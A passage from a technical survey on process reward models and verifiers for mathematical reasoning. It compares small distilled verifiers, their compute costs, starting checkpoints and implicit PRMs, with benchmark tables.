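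Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a 396M-parameter model, to predict Weaver's scores. They also trained it to predict a plain average of the verifiers' scores. The table compares the results (%) on 100 solutions per problem from Llama 3.3 70B. GPQA Diamond is a difficult subset of GPQA, and the two MMLU sets contain exam questions from many subjects.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
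|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| 396M model, plain average | 89.1 | 62.8 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| 396M model, Weaver's labels | 91.4 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| Full Weaver ensemble | 93.4 | 73.2 | 94.9 | 90.2 |

Weaver's labels added nine points on GPQA Diamond and two or three on MATH-500 and MMLU Pro, but none on MMLU College. On MATH-500, the small model kept about 98% of the full ensemble's accuracy and 87% of the ensemble's gain over taking the first solution.

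Filtering the training examples can matter as much as the choice of teacher model. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, a generative verifier that reasons about every step. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the training examples by checking solutions from PRM800K. The team kept only the examples whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step.

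Requiring only the final verdict to be right increased the training set from 65,000 examples to 128,000, but the resulting 1.5B verifier was clearly worse. The extra examples presumably included many that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

A good filter can let a small model outperform its teacher. The main version of ThinkPRM used just 1,000 examples, which contain about 8,000 step labels. The table shows its F1 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. These scores measure only whether the verifier correctly accepts or rejects the whole solution, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores for finding the first error.

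| Starting model | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after | Omni-MATH before | Omni-MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

The trained 1.5B verifier scored over 20 points higher than the untrained 32B model that wrote its training examples. Some of its improvement came from learning to finish its answers in the right format. More than half of its outputs were unusable before training, and about 2% were afterwards. The 1.5B model also finished slightly ahead of the trained 7B and 32B models, but the table is a poor guide to the effect of size because the team trained all the weights of the two smaller models and only small added matrices in the two larger ones.

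In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined two sources of labels for another generative verifier. They first measured how much each step changed the success rate of sampled continuations, dividing the rate after the step by the rate before it. If seven of eight continuations succeed before the faulty step 4 and two of eight after it, the ratio is 2/7, or 0.29. The training labels mark a step as good only if this ratio is at least 0.8, so step 4 counts as bad, whereas the ordinary hard label would have marked it as good.

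QwQ-32B then labeled the same steps with the help of code. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution in which the two sets of labels differed on any step, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

Better labels can't make up for every reduction in size. The generative 0.6B *LeanPRM* verifier scored far below the 4B one, even though both were trained on the same labels.

### More computation for each judgement

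Small verifiers may also succeed because they use more computation on each solution. ThinkPRM and GenPRM both write out their reasoning, so we can infer little from their results about how well a discriminative PRM of the same size could perform.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this by training a discriminative PRM from the same 1.5B model on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 step labels, almost 90 times as many as ThinkPRM used. ThinkPRM still did about five points better when guiding a 3B generator through MATH-500 problems. The test used only 100 problems, so the gap is about five problems. The comparison also combines two advantages, since ThinkPRM's written examples teach the model how to check a step as well as what the verdict should be.

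A cleaner test keeps the trained verifier fixed and has it judge each solution several times. Averaging four judgements raised ThinkPRM-1.5B's accuracy in guided search by more than five points. Zhao and colleagues also relied on repeated judgements when their 1.5B verifier beat GPT-4o, which scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, and when their 7B verifier beat Zhang and colleagues' 72B PRM.

Another option is to give some of the work to an external program. Kang and colleagues asked Llama models with 1B and 3B parameters to check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the answers were wrong by up to 5%. The 1B model became much less accurate as the sums grew longer, while the 3B model's accuracy stayed steady. The 1B model regained most of its lost accuracy when it wrote a short Python program to check the sum.

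The team's explanation is that a small model can't memorise enough arithmetic. They consider a verifier that checks whether a + b = c, where a and b are below some limit M. There are roughly 2M³ combinations of a, b and c, or about two billion when M is 1,000. Under their assumptions, a near-perfect verifier must store an amount of information that grows as M³ if it has no tools, but none if it has a calculator. Kang and colleagues present this as an idealised illustration. A model that has learned how to add doesn't need to store every combination, so the bound probably exaggerates how much a real verifier has to memorise.

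Their method, T1, applies the same idea to whole solutions. A small model writes up to four programs to check each solution, and T1 rejects the solution if none of them returns "True". A distilled PRM then scores the remaining solutions. The table shows the accuracy of each part of the system on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-1B.

| Selection method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.8 |
| Distilled PRM | 47.4 |
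| Program check | 52.4 |
| Program check and distilled PRM | 53.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the programs. Adding the PRM to the program check gained 0.8 points, or four problems. In one of the paper's examples, the program went beyond checking arithmetic and solved the equation from scratch, which is closer to a second attempt at the problem than to a check of the written steps.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Kang and colleagues also tested a generative 1B verifier, which reached 45.4% on its own. A second round of checking without tools raised this to 46.0%, while the program check raised it to 50.6%. With the program check, the 1B verifier beat an 8B generative verifier that had no tools.

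The 1B model was trained on example programs written by GPT-4o mini. On test solutions, its programs gave the same verdict as GPT-4o mini's 76.9% of the time. The rates for 3B and 8B models were 79.7% and 79.1%, so a larger model would have removed few of the disagreements. Some of the errors were trivial, such as a program rejecting a correct answer because the answer was in a different algebraic form.

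### Easier tests

A small verifier can also look good because its test is easy. Zhang and colleagues report that Skywork's 1.5B PRM scored 59.0 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench but 19.2 on Omni-MATH. A developer who tested it only on grade-school problems would greatly overestimate how well it handles harder ones.

But small size can't be the main reason for this drop, because Skywork's 7B PRM dropped even further, from 70.8 to 21.0. Skywork's training data is the likelier cause, since other 7B PRMs got better results. A 1.5B PRM with better labels might therefore do much better on Omni-MATH.

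With the 1B model, T1's program check improved accuracy on difficulty levels 2 to 4 of MATH-500 but reduced it on level 5, the hardest. The check also reduced accuracy in geometry, where a short program is less likely to capture the reasoning.

Weaver's small model had a different advantage, which was training on problems from the same benchmark as the test. The results in the table above come from training on 80% of each benchmark and testing on the rest. With less training data, the small model did much worse:

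| Share of benchmark used for training | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.4 | 42.6 |
| 20% | 83.9 | 52.7 |
| 50% | 88.2 | 63.1 |
| 80% | 91.4 | 71.8 |

With 5% of the data, the 396M model was no better than taking the first solution. It needed about 20% of MATH-500, or 10,000 solutions, to match majority vote. This suggests that the model learned more about these benchmarks than about judging solutions in general. The results would be less convincing still if solutions to the same problem appeared in both training and test data, since the model could then learn the right answers. Such a model could still help a developer with a steady supply of similar problems, but there is little reason to expect it to work on a new kind of problem.

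Small verifiers can also do well on hard problems. ThinkPRM-1.5B scored about 76 on both olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, although it only had to accept or reject each solution. Judging is also harder for a small verifier when a much larger model generated the solution.

### How much computation does a small verifier save?

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it processes. This estimate leaves out some of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text, but it is accurate enough for comparing models on short solutions.

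Suppose a 7B model generates eight solutions of 500 tokens each. That takes 2 × 7 billion × 4,000 = 56 trillion operations. Scoring them with a 72B PRM takes 2 × 72 billion × 4,000 = 576 trillion, about ten times as many. The table shows the number of operations needed to score the same eight solutions with other verifiers, ignoring the tokens of the problem.

| Verifier | Tokens written per solution | Operations (trillions) | Cost relative to generation |
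|---|---|---|---|
| 396M, discriminative | 0 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 1.5B, discriminative | 0 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 7B, discriminative | 0 | 56 | 1 |
| 72B, discriminative | 0 | 576 | 10 |
| 1.5B, generative | 1,000 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 1.5B, generative | 5,000 | 132 | 2.4 |

The two generative rows cover the usual length of ThinkPRM's output, between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. A 1.5B verifier that generates more than about 1,800 tokens per solution uses more compute than a 7B PRM that generates none. It matches the 72B PRM's compute at about 23,500 tokens. Probes that take the policy's hidden states as input can use less compute than anything in the table, because the policy has already processed the text.

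A verifier should also be compared with other uses of the same compute. Scoring eight solutions with the 72B PRM takes as much compute as generating about 80 more solutions with the 7B model, which a developer could use for a majority vote. Scoring the eight with a 1.5B PRM takes less compute than generating two more, so even a modest gain in accuracy can justify it.

Once the verifier is very small, shrinking it further hardly reduces total computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say their 396M model cuts computation by 99.97%, but they also report that the total falls from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) per problem, a saving of 97%. The figures are consistent if the totals include generating the 100 solutions with the 70B model. The small verifier adds only 0.57% to the computation used for generation.

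Distillation also takes computation up front. If a 72B PRM labels a million solutions to train a small one, it uses as much computation as it would to score eight solutions to each of 125,000 problems. Training a 1.5B model on those labels adds relatively little. Distillation therefore saves computation only if the small verifier will judge solutions to well over 100,000 problems, unless someone has already published the labels or the model.

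### Why the time taken is different

Ten times as much arithmetic doesn't necessarily take ten times as long, because running time also depends on how often the processor reads the model's weights from memory. A generator writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read all the weights for each one. A discriminative verifier already has the whole solution, so it can process all the tokens together, with far fewer reads of the weights.

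As a rough example, assume a processor that each second can read 3 trillion bytes from memory and perform 400 trillion operations. At two bytes per parameter, a 7B model's weights occupy 14 billion bytes, so reading them once takes about 4.7 milliseconds. The model must read them for each token it adds, so writing all eight 500-token solutions in parallel takes about 2.3 seconds. The arithmetic alone would take only 0.14 seconds.

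The 72B PRM needs about 1.4 seconds for its arithmetic and 0.05 seconds to read its weights once. On these assumptions, scoring the solutions takes less time than writing them, even though it takes ten times as many operations. A 1.5B generative verifier that writes 5,000 tokens would need about five seconds, longer than the 72B PRM.

When a busy server generates hundreds of solutions at once, each read of the generator's weights serves all of them, and arithmetic becomes the main limit on speed. The 72B PRM's share of the total time then moves closer to its share of the arithmetic operations.

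Memory is another constraint. The weights of a 72B model take up 144 GB, which is more than many processors can hold, so the developer has to split the model across several, which adds communication overhead. Saad-Falcon and colleagues assign eight GPUs to each 70B verifier and one to their 396M model. A small verifier can often share a processor with the generator, which is especially useful in guided search, where the generator has to wait for scores after every step.

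## Is a math-specialized checkpoint a better start than a general one?

A mathematical checkpoint is a reasonable default for a PRM that will judge mathematics, but there is little evidence that it beats a general checkpoint of the same size. The best-controlled comparison covers only mathematical models, and it shows that a small PRM can gain a lot from starting with a model that has already learned to write solutions on request. Comparisons of mathematical models with general ones give mixed results, and the models also differ in age, size or training.

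### Kinds of starting checkpoint

A language model goes through several rounds of training, and a developer can start a PRM from the weights saved after any of them.

| Checkpoint | Training so far | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Predicting the next token in a broad mix of text | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Further pretrained on mathematics | The same, followed by a large amount of mathematical text | Qwen2-Math-1.5B |
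| Instruction-tuned | Pretraining, then example answers to many kinds of request | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Math-instruction-tuned | Mathematical text, then worked solutions to problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
| Trained for long reasoning | Long solutions in which the model checks and corrects itself | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |

The categories of math-specialized, general and reasoning checkpoints overlap. DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen from Qwen2.5-Math and the 14B version from the general Qwen2.5, so the two smaller models are math-specialized as well as reasoning checkpoints. General models, too, are trained on a great deal of mathematics. The starting checkpoint can also be a copy of the policy, which may be of any of these kinds.

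A PRM can most clearly inherit knowledge from its starting checkpoint. To give step 4 of the fraction problem a low score, the model has to recognise that twice 7 is 14, and an olympiad solution may require it to recognise a misused theorem. Further pretraining on mathematics should help with both. Training on worked solutions also familiarises the model with the kind of text a PRM reads. Training for long reasoning gives it practice at going back over earlier steps, but a discriminative PRM may benefit less from that because it can't write out its reasoning.

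A PRM might also inherit calibration from its starting checkpoint. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, while later training towards preferred answers can make a model overconfident. Inherited calibration should matter little for a PRM with a new scoring head, because the cross-entropy loss fits its probabilities to the step labels. It could matter more for a verifier that uses the probability of a word such as "yes" as its score. Khalifa and colleagues warn that such scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

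Finally, if most of the solutions in a checkpoint's training data were correct, the model may accept any solution it is given, and the step labels then have to train it to reject incorrect steps.

### What developers usually choose

The preference for math checkpoints goes back at least to Lightman et al., who trained GPT-4 further on math before making it a verifier. After Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in 2024, its instruction-tuned versions became a common starting point. Zheng et al. and Zhang et al. both used them, and Skywork's PRMs are built on models from the same family.

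Developers of ORMs made similar choices. *AceMath* (2024) describes 7B and 72B ORMs that start from the project's own math-instruction-tuned models. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) describes a generative ORM that starts from the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its developers first adapted the Llama model to mathematics by fine-tuning it on the correct solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct's attempts at 70,000 problems.

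The practice of starting from math checkpoints is only weak evidence that they are better, because a team that has just trained a math model has an obvious reason to use it. Some newer work, such as the size comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, starts from general models.

### Six mathematical checkpoints with the same labels

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, trained PRMs from six mathematical checkpoints on the Math-Shepherd data. They used the same loss each time. It ranks the steps of a solution against one another, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss treats each step separately. In the fraction problem, steps 1 to 3 are right and steps 4 and 5 are wrong. If the PRM gives them scores s₁ to s₅, the part of the loss for step 3 is

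−log [exp(s₃) / (1 + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄ + 4) + exp(s₅ + 4))].

Reducing this pushes s₃ above the other scores. The added 4 makes a wrong step count about 55 times as much as a correct step with the same score, so training concentrates on separating correct steps from wrong ones.

Each PRM then chose among 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 solutions to every problem in MATH-500. The table gives the accuracy (%) averaged over those five settings, for solutions from three generators.

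| Starting checkpoint | MetaMath-Mistral-7B solutions | MuggleMath-13B solutions | Llama-3-70B-Instruct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one solution | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 33.2 | 30.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 43.5 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, base | 40.8 | 35.8 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, after reinforcement learning | 42.2 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| MetaMath-7B | 32.2 | 29.3 | 44.2 |
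| MetaMath-13B | 33.2 | 30.9 | 45.6 |

The two Qwen checkpoints have the same size and the same mathematical pretraining, but one is also instruction-tuned. The tuned one made the better PRM in all 15 combinations of generator and number of solutions, by 5 to 14 points. The difference is too large and consistent to be due to chance in the choice of problems, although each checkpoint appears to have had only one training run.

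For DeepSeek-Math, the gain from instruction tuning and reinforcement learning was smaller. The later checkpoint beat the base checkpoint in 11 of the 15 combinations and averaged two points higher. Most of the gain came from Llama-3-70B solutions. With 128 solutions from either of the other generators, the base checkpoint was slightly better.

The value of later training may therefore depend on the model's size or on what the training contained. A 1.5B model has more to gain from seeing worked solutions if it struggles to follow them after pretraining alone. After instruction tuning, the 1.5B Qwen model did about as well as the 7B DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning.

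Fine-tuning on worked solutions alone doesn't guarantee a good starting checkpoint. The MetaMath models are Llama 2 models fine-tuned on mathematics problems without further pretraining on mathematical text. Even the 13B version did worse than the untuned DeepSeek model, which had that pretraining. But Llama 2 was also an older and weaker general model, so pretraining on mathematical text can't explain the whole difference.

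The order of the checkpoints might change with a different loss. Li and Li also trained a PRM from the base DeepSeek model with cross-entropy. With 128 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it reached 39.8%, compared with 47.8% for the ranking loss. The choice of loss mattered about as much as instruction tuning did for the Qwen model. All six checkpoints are math-specialized, so the experiment can't show how a general model of the same age would have done.

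### Which round of training helps?

Reward models trained on human preferences give a closer look at the rounds of training. They score whole responses, so they aren't PRMs, but developers make them in much the same way. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from different versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same small preference dataset. They searched for a good learning rate for each version so that an unsuitable setting wouldn't count against it.

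The table gives accuracy (%) on RewardBench, where the reward model has to pick the better of two responses. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released the weights after each round of training.

| Starting checkpoint | Reasoning questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3, after example answers | 85.8 | 84.2 |
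| Tülu 3, after preference training | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Training on example answers accounted for all of the improvement, and each later round of training reduced it. On reasoning questions, the finished Tülu model was a slightly worse starting point than the raw pretrained one, which is surprising because its last round of training rewarded correct answers, partly to improve mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that only 31% of the reasoning questions are about mathematics and the rest are about code, so the drop may not apply to mathematical verifiers.

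The pattern fits Li and Li's results quite well. In both experiments, instruction tuning came with a large gain, while reinforcement learning had a small or negative effect. Developers with access to intermediate checkpoints should probably try the one saved after instruction tuning as well as the finished model.

### Mathematical and general backbones with similar labels

Two 7B PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd labels allow a rough comparison of backbones. Zhang and colleagues trained one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and compared it with the one Wang and colleagues had released. Wang and colleagues' PRM predates Qwen2.5-Math, so it must have a different backbone, apparently the general model Mistral-7B. The table gives both PRMs' ProcessBench results as percentages.

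| Subset | Errors found, older backbone | Errors found, Qwen2.5-Math | Correct accepted, older backbone | Correct accepted, Qwen2.5-Math | F1, older backbone | F1, Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 95.9 | 47.9 | 62.5 |
| MATH | 18.0 | 18.9 | 82.0 | 96.6 | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.0 | 7.4 | 71.1 | 93.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 14.2 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 95.0 | 23.8 | 7.7 |
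| Average | | | | | 31.5 | 28.9 |

The older PRM has the higher average, but the mathematical PRM did better on both measures for GSM8K and MATH. On the two olympiad subsets, the mathematical PRM accepted nearly every solution, so it missed most of the errors but also rejected far fewer correct solutions than the older PRM. Its low F1 may partly reflect a threshold that was too lenient.

Best-of-8 avoids this problem because it depends only on how the PRM ranks the solutions. On the seven benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, the older PRM averaged 64.2% and the math-specialized one 64.3%. The comparison is still loose because different teams trained the two PRMs and may have used different settings.

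RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B are named after the models that wrote their training solutions, not after their backbones. Both have a general Llama-3.1 backbone. Their developers followed the Math-Shepherd labelling method, and the PRMs scored 28.4 and 26.6 on ProcessBench, close to the math-specialized model's 28.9.

All four PRMs were poor at finding errors, so their labels may have limited them more than their backbones did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 56.5 when Zheng and colleagues trained it on PRM800K's human labels. A mathematical backbone might have a clearer advantage with labels of that quality.

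The published results with human labels don't settle this question. Khalifa and colleagues trained discriminative PRMs on all of PRM800K, starting from the 1.5B and 14B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen. Neither is the same size as the 7B Qwen2.5-Math PRM, and their F1 scores don't measure how well they find the first wrong step.

The nearest match is the general Qwen3-4B, which used a fifth of the human labels and did as well as the math-specialized 7B backbone. But Qwen3-4B is also from a newer generation and was trained in long reasoning, and either could have made up for its lack of math specialization.

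### General models are better critics when prompted

Without verifier training, general models can be much better at finding errors than math-specialized models of the same size. Zheng and colleagues gave instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models a problem and a solution, and asked each to write a critique and name the first wrong step. They took the most common answer from eight attempts. The table shows the average F1 on ProcessBench.

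| Size | General | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32.6 | 19.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B | 52.2 | – | 37.8 |
| 32B | 49.3 | – | 56.1 |
| 72B | 61.2 | 45.5 | – |

The math-specialized models scored 13 to 16 points lower than the general ones. At 72B, the whole gap came from missed errors. Averaged over the four subsets, the math-specialized model found 31% of the errors, while the general model found 46%. The math-specialized model also accepted slightly more of the correct solutions (96% versus 93%), so it seems to have had a stronger bias toward accepting solutions.

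However, specialisation doesn't always make a model a worse critic. The 32B coding model beat the general 32B model by seven points, even though the solutions were all mathematical.

There is good reason to doubt that the general models' advantage would survive fine-tuning. A prompted critic has to understand an unusual request, write a useful critique and give its verdict in the right form. A model trained almost entirely to solve problems may fail at any of these. Zheng and colleagues had to use special sampling settings to get normal output from the Qwen2.5-Math models. A discriminative PRM needs hidden states that distinguish good steps from bad ones, not a written critique, and fine-tuning can bring out information that the model didn't use when prompted.

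Fine-tuning on PRM800K raised the 7B math-specialized model's score from 19.9 as a prompted critic to 56.5, well above the prompted general model's 32.6. The general model might have improved just as much with the same training, but neither Zheng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a PRM made from it.

A PRM's tendency to accept wrong steps also depends on its training labels. On Omni-MATH, Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which started from this checkpoint, found 4.0% of the errors when trained on Math-Shepherd labels and 29.8% when trained on human labels. The first PRM's leniency therefore can't be a fixed property of the mathematical checkpoint.

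Prompting results also depend on what the prompt asks the model to do. Khalifa and colleagues used three prompts to have QwQ-32B-Preview judge the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. On Omni-MATH, its F1 for accepting or rejecting solutions was 36.6 when it had to label every step, 55.5 when it gave one verdict, and 69.0 when it looked for the first wrong step. That 32-point range is twice the gap between the mathematical and general 72B models.

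### Starting points for generative verifiers

When a verifier writes out its reasoning, its starting checkpoint affects both how it judges and how it writes. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two starting checkpoints for a generative verifier that judges whole solutions. One was the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on judgements and solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on the same data, rewarding correct verdicts.

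The test had 3,740 solutions to difficult competition problems, half of them correct. The verifier that started from the pretrained model judged 68.9% of them correctly, and the one that started from the fine-tuned model judged 81.7% correctly. The first also learned more slowly and levelled off after 400 to 500 training steps, so a slightly longer run probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

The better start helped a lot, but for several reasons. The examples taught the model a format, a style of long reasoning and some of a much stronger model's knowledge. A discriminative PRM gains nothing from the format and may gain little from the reasoning style.

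In another experiment, more relevant to mathematical checkpoints, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on judgements alone or on judgements mixed with solutions to reasoning problems. Adding the solutions, which contained no judging, raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.1%, or about 34 more correct judgements out of 3,740. Practice at solving problems thus seems to make a model slightly better at judging them.

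The results also show that math-specialized models aren't the only ones that accept too many incorrect solutions. When prompted as a judge, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that started from the same pretrained weights, accepted 90% of the correct solutions and 43% of the incorrect ones. The trained verifier accepted 89% and 25%, so training to judge removed much of the leniency with little loss of accuracy on correct solutions.

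### Outside mathematics

Starting from a math-specialized checkpoint could be a disadvantage when the PRM has to judge other subjects. Tests of existing PRMs suggest that math training can cause problems, but they don't separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from that of the step labels, which usually come from math too.

Khalifa and colleagues tested verifiers trained on PRM800K on 86 physics questions from GPQA and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The discriminative PRM's accuracy on physics fell sharply when it had 32 solutions to choose from. The generative ThinkPRM was about eight points (roughly seven questions) ahead on physics and 4.5 points (roughly nine problems) ahead on programming.

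Both verifiers started from the same reasoning checkpoint, so the checkpoint can't explain the difference between them. The discriminative PRM was trained on far more mathematical step labels than ThinkPRM, and it couldn't reason about an unfamiliar subject before giving a score. ThinkPRM also did worse outside mathematics when its mathematical training set grew from 1,000 examples to 65,000, although its results on MATH-500 improved.

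The 7B PRM of Zhang and colleagues, which has a mathematical backbone and mathematical labels, also struggled on the programming problems. Transfer to science was better in their own tests, which include MMLU STEM, a set of exam questions in science, technology and mathematics. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy for PRMs that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct.

| Selection method | MMLU STEM accuracy (%) |
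|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.8 |
| 7B PRM, Math-Shepherd labels | 69.3 |
| 7B PRM, human labels | 70.9 |
| 7B PRM, filtered labels | 74.5 |
| 72B PRM, filtered labels | 81.1 |

Changing the training data while keeping the same 7B starting checkpoint moved the result from well below majority vote to slightly above it. The 72B PRM beat majority vote by more than seven points, its largest gain on any of the seven benchmarks. A PRM that starts from a mathematical checkpoint can therefore still be useful in nearby subjects, although some of this benchmark's questions are mathematical.

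For subjects further from math, step labels from the subject may matter more than the starting checkpoint. Hou and colleagues' 9B PRM, which had a general backbone, did poorly on GPQA, and they attributed this to missing step labels.

A checkpoint that is already good at the target subject still seems worth trying. Ahrabian and colleagues tried to predict which of 40 chat models would make reward models that do well on RewardBench. Their formula used the number of parameters and scores on four benchmarks, two of which tested coding and none mathematics. This fits RewardBench, whose reasoning questions are mostly about code. A developer building a PRM for programs might therefore do better to start from a coding model than a mathematical one.

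## What changes when the verifier starts as a copy of the policy?

The policy is a convenient starting checkpoint for a verifier, and the copy can work well if it keeps training on the policy's latest solutions. There is little evidence that a copy beats an unrelated checkpoint of similar ability, because the main experiment on starting points used two PRMs that were both derived from the policy. Related models tend to accept one another's wrong answers, but that finding comes from prompted verifiers that weren't trained to judge.

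### Three kinds of overlap

A verifier can share its starting weights, its model family or its training data with the policy. Papers often run these together.

| Overlap | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Copies the policy's checkpoint and trains the copy to judge |
| Model family | Starts from a relative of the policy, such as an 8B Llama model that will judge a 70B one |
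| Training data | Trains a backbone of any origin on solutions or continuations that the policy wrote |

A verifier that starts as a copy of the policy has its own weights, which diverge from the policy's as each model trains. This differs from using a single network for both jobs.

The two RLHFlow PRMs share a backbone but learned from solutions by different models, Mistral and DeepSeek, so comparing them roughly isolates the effect of training data. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested both on MATH-500. With 64 candidates per problem from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the PRM trained on Mistral solutions reached 30.2% and the one trained on DeepSeek solutions reached 25.2%. With candidates from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the DeepSeek-trained PRM did better, at 55.8% against 50.6%. The rankings were the same with 4 and 16 candidates.

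A verifier seems to benefit from training on solutions like those it will score, even if its starting weights come from another model family. If one dataset were better in general, the same PRM should have performed best both times.

### The arguments for and against a copy

A verifier copied from the policy starts with hidden states that already encode the kind of solution it will judge, because the policy was trained on solutions with the same notation, length and way of dividing a problem into steps. An unrelated model might score a correct step low just because the notation is unfamiliar. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) adds another reason to start from the policy, arguing that training a model to solve problems with reinforcement learning is enough to give it some ability to judge steps.

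The argument against a copy is that it may share the policy's errors. Suppose the policy often expands 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 7, as in step 4 of the fraction problem. The copy starts with the same weights that make this mistake likely, so its hidden states may contain no sign that the step is wrong. An unrelated model also makes errors, but probably not all the same ones.

Training labels can correct some of the errors the verifier shares with the policy. Checking against the known answer adds information the policy lacks, and the mistake in step 4 usually leads to a wrong answer. Errors that still reach the right answer are harder to remove, because neither the answer check nor the copy's starting weights would reveal them.

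### Step rewards from a ratio of probabilities

The implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues makes direct use of a copied checkpoint. It has no scoring head and needs no step labels. Its reward for a token is

r = β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the token after the text so far, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. Training and scoring work as follows.

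1. The developer makes two copies of a checkpoint, freezes one as the reference and trains the other.
2. Both models read a complete solution and give a probability to each token.
3. Adding up the token rewards within a step gives the step's reward, and adding up all of them gives the solution's reward, R.
4. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−R), turns R into a predicted probability that the final answer is right. The cross-entropy loss compares this with the answer check.
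5. After training, the developer reads off the step rewards. Yuan and colleagues ranked each solution by its lowest one.

Here is the calculation for steps 3 and 4 of the fraction problem, with invented probabilities for the text of each step.

| | Step 3 (correct) | Step 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Copy's probability before training | 0.50 | 0.20 |
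| Reward before training | 0.05 × ln 1 = 0 | 0.05 × ln 1 = 0 |
| Copy's probability after training | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Reward after training | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 | 0.05 × ln 0.1 = −0.115 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and every reward is zero. The predicted probability is 0.5 for every solution, right or wrong. After training, the rewards for the two steps add up to −0.106, which gives a probability of 0.47.

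The labels cover whole solutions, but training can still single out step 4. Training raises the probability of all the text in correct solutions and lowers it for all the text in incorrect ones. Step 3 appears in both kinds of solution, so the increases and decreases largely cancel. Step 4 appears mostly in incorrect solutions, so its probability falls.

Yuan and colleagues also proved what the running total of rewards means. After step t, the total equals

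Q_t = β log E[exp(R/β)],

where E is an average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The proof splits R into a part for the text already written, which is fixed, and a part for the rest. For the rest, the average ratio is the sum of π_ref × (π/π_ref) over all continuations. That is just the sum of π, which is 1, so only the part for the written text remains. Q_t always lies between the plain average of the possible final rewards and the largest of them. A step's reward is the change in Q_t, so it estimates how much the step improved the solution's prospects.

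The proof does not establish that the step rewards are accurate. It holds for any two language models, including two identical ones, for which both sides are zero. It ties the step rewards to the model's own final reward R, which may be wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises the related objection that training fits only complete solutions, while the model later has to score unfinished ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which such token rewards fit the training data but often generalise poorly.

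R also can't be a well-calibrated forecast, because the average of π/π_ref across the reference model's solutions is 1. If 45% of those solutions are correct, the average ratio among the correct ones is at most 1/0.45, or 2.2. Their average reward is then at most 0.05 × ln 2.2 ≈ 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.51. The rewards can still rank solutions well, since ranking depends only on their order.

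### Changing the reference model

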